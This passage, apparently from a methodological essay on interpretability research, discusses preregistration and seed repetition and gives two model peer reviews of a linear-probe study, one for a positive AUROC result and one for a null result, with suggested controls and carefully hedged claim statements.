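Preregistration means recording the planned analysis before seeing the results. It addresses selective reporting more directly than repeated seeds do, because the plan can specify the framing, the layer and the pass mark as well as the seed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychology and the social sciences adopted preregistration after their replication crisis.

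Preregistration proved useful in Noël's study, where all seeds were fixed at 0. Noël withdrew a recommendation to leave out the first and last layers, which had looked like an improvement to the method, after a preregistered test on new framings put the change in the reliability coefficient between −0.283 and +0.244. Noël also wrote down two predictions about later models before reading the data. One held, but the prediction that prompt format would matter more for larger models failed.

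Preregistration is hard to enforce for probing experiments because they take minutes, so a researcher could run one first and register it afterwards. A clinical trial takes months to collect data, which makes its registration date better evidence that the plan came before the results. Registering a probing experiment is more convincing when the test material doesn't exist yet, for example when another team has yet to write the prompts.

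*Metascience of pull requests* (Recht, 2025) reports the statistician Andrew Gelman's view that preregistration is valuable but should not be required. Recht agrees, and would mandate only stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. Open code would help both sides of the dispute over seeds, because anyone could change every seed and see what happens. However, published code doesn't reveal the versions that its authors tried and discarded.

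The best uniform rule would be to repeat the measurement across whatever the claim generalises over, as Méloux and colleagues did for circuits. In most probing studies, this means refitting the probe on bootstrap samples, and testing several framings if the claim extends beyond one. The repeats should include different seeds only when the seed changes the result.

### A review of the 400-prompt study

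The following review uses ICML's format, including its soundness scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

> The authors ran an 8B chat model on 400 prompts, half of which contain the concept, and fitted a logistic regression probe to one layer's activation at the last prompt token. They obtained an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out prompts and conclude with high confidence that the model represents the concept. The probe clearly separates these two kinds of prompt, with a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 0.89 if the prompts are independent, but the authors have not shown whether it responds to the concept or to a difference in wording or format. I rate soundness 2 (fair). I am not asking for repeated decoding seeds, and greedy decoding is not a weakness here, because the model computes these activations before it generates any text. Please train a classifier that only counts words to separate the 400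 prompts, and report its AUROC. Then please write about 200 new prompts on which that classifier scores close to 0.5, choose a pass mark, and score the existing probe on them without refitting. A score of 0.75 or more would raise my soundness rating to 3, while a score near 0.5 would mean that the title and abstract should describe a difference in wording. Please also put the same items in at least five other framings and report every result. If any framing scores near 0.6, the claim should be limited to the framings that work. If the prompts share templates, please keep each template on one side of the split and resample whole templates for the interval, which could become more than twice as wide. If any step depends on a seed, please change every seed at once and report the new AUROC. If it differs by less than 0.005, I won't ask for more seeds. If it differs by more, please average over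 20 data splits. A second model would be necessary only for a claim about 8B models in general, and an ablation only for a claim that the model uses the concept.

The requests are in order of how much the answers could change the evaluation. In the illustrative calculation, the test in the first request either raises the probability of claim 3 from 0.40 to 0.83 or lowers it to 0.18. The framings come second because a score from one framing gives no information about the others. The template question affects the width of the interval more than the conclusion, and the seed check will probably change nothing. Authors who want to start with the easiest work could reverse the order, since the seed check and the template analysis need no new prompts.

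If the authors can do only the seed check, and the score doesn't change, they could defend this statement:

> In this version of the model, a linear probe at one layer distinguishes our prompts with the concept from those without it (AUROC 0.85, 95% interval 0.81 to 0.89 over prompts, one framing). A rerun with every seed changed gave the same score. We have moderate confidence that new prompts written in the same way would give a similar result. We have low confidence that the probe tracks the concept rather than the wording. We did not test other models, or whether this model uses the information.

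The interval assumes independent prompts, so authors who used templates would need a different interval. If the probe then passes the test in the first request, they can change "low confidence" to "moderate confidence" and name the cue that the test removed. For high confidence, the probe would also need to pass a second test that breaks a different cue.

### A review of the null version

Suppose the probe had scored an AUROC of 0.53 on the same 400 prompts, and the researchers had concluded with high confidence that the model does not represent the concept. With 200 prompts in each class, the standard error is about 0.029 and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.58, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the lack of a strong signal. The greater risk is that the model does represent the concept but the probe missed it, because of a bug or because it was fitted on too few examples.

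This risk affects how far a null result should lower confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior probability is 0.50 that some linear probe at this layer could reach 0.65. An untested pipeline might return a null result 40% of the time if such a probe exists, and 95% of the time if none does. A null result then lowers the probability to 0.30. If the researchers first show that their pipeline reliably recovers a planted signal of that strength, the 40% might fall to 5%, and the same null result would lower the probability to 0.05.

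Conferences accept null results. ACL Rolling Review lists "the results are negative" among the poor reasons for criticising a paper. The NeurIPS 2026 reviewing guidelines have a category for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result. The result must be surprising and matter to the field, and the paper must offer a deeper analysis than the observation that an experiment didn't work as hoped, but it doesn't have to offer a solution. Barez and colleagues consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded.

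> The paper reports an AUROC of 0.53 and concludes that the model does not represent the concept. The result places a useful limit on this probe, but the paper does not show that its method would find the concept if it were present, so I rate soundness 2 (fair). First, please plant signals of several strengths in the activations, including one that should give an AUROC of about 0.60, and run the same code with and without them. If the probe misses the planted signals, the paper cannot support any conclusion about the concept. Second, please fit the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the fitting data, using a planted signal. If the score is still rising, the null result may reflect the size of the dataset. Third, please state the lowest AUROC that would matter and justify it with a reason that does not depend on the result, which the authors have already seen. The present data already rule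 out 0.60 for this probe, but ruling out 0.55 would take about 370 more prompts in each class, even if the true value is exactly 0.5. Fourth, if the claim is about the whole model, please test the other layers and token positions, and a probe with a hidden layer. Otherwise, please name the layer and the type of probe in the title or abstract. Rerunning the same prompts would not strengthen the conclusion, but if the probe starts from random weights and stops early, please also report the scores for several starting seeds.

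Here the positive control comes first because the other answers mean little without it. The authors could add hundreds of prompts and confirm very precisely that a broken probe scores 0.5. Until they have run the control, they could defend this statement:

> A logistic regression probe at one layer did not distinguish our prompts with the concept from those without it (AUROC 0.53, 95% upper limit 0.58 over prompts, one framing). We have not yet shown that this method can detect a signal of known strength. We therefore have low confidence that the concept is not linearly readable at this layer, and we draw no conclusion about other layers, kinds of probe or models.

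If the pipeline recovers the planted signals and fitting the probe on more examples no longer raises the score, the authors can replace the last two sentences with a stronger claim, stating with moderate confidence that no linear probe at this layer would reach an AUROC of 0.65 on prompts like these.
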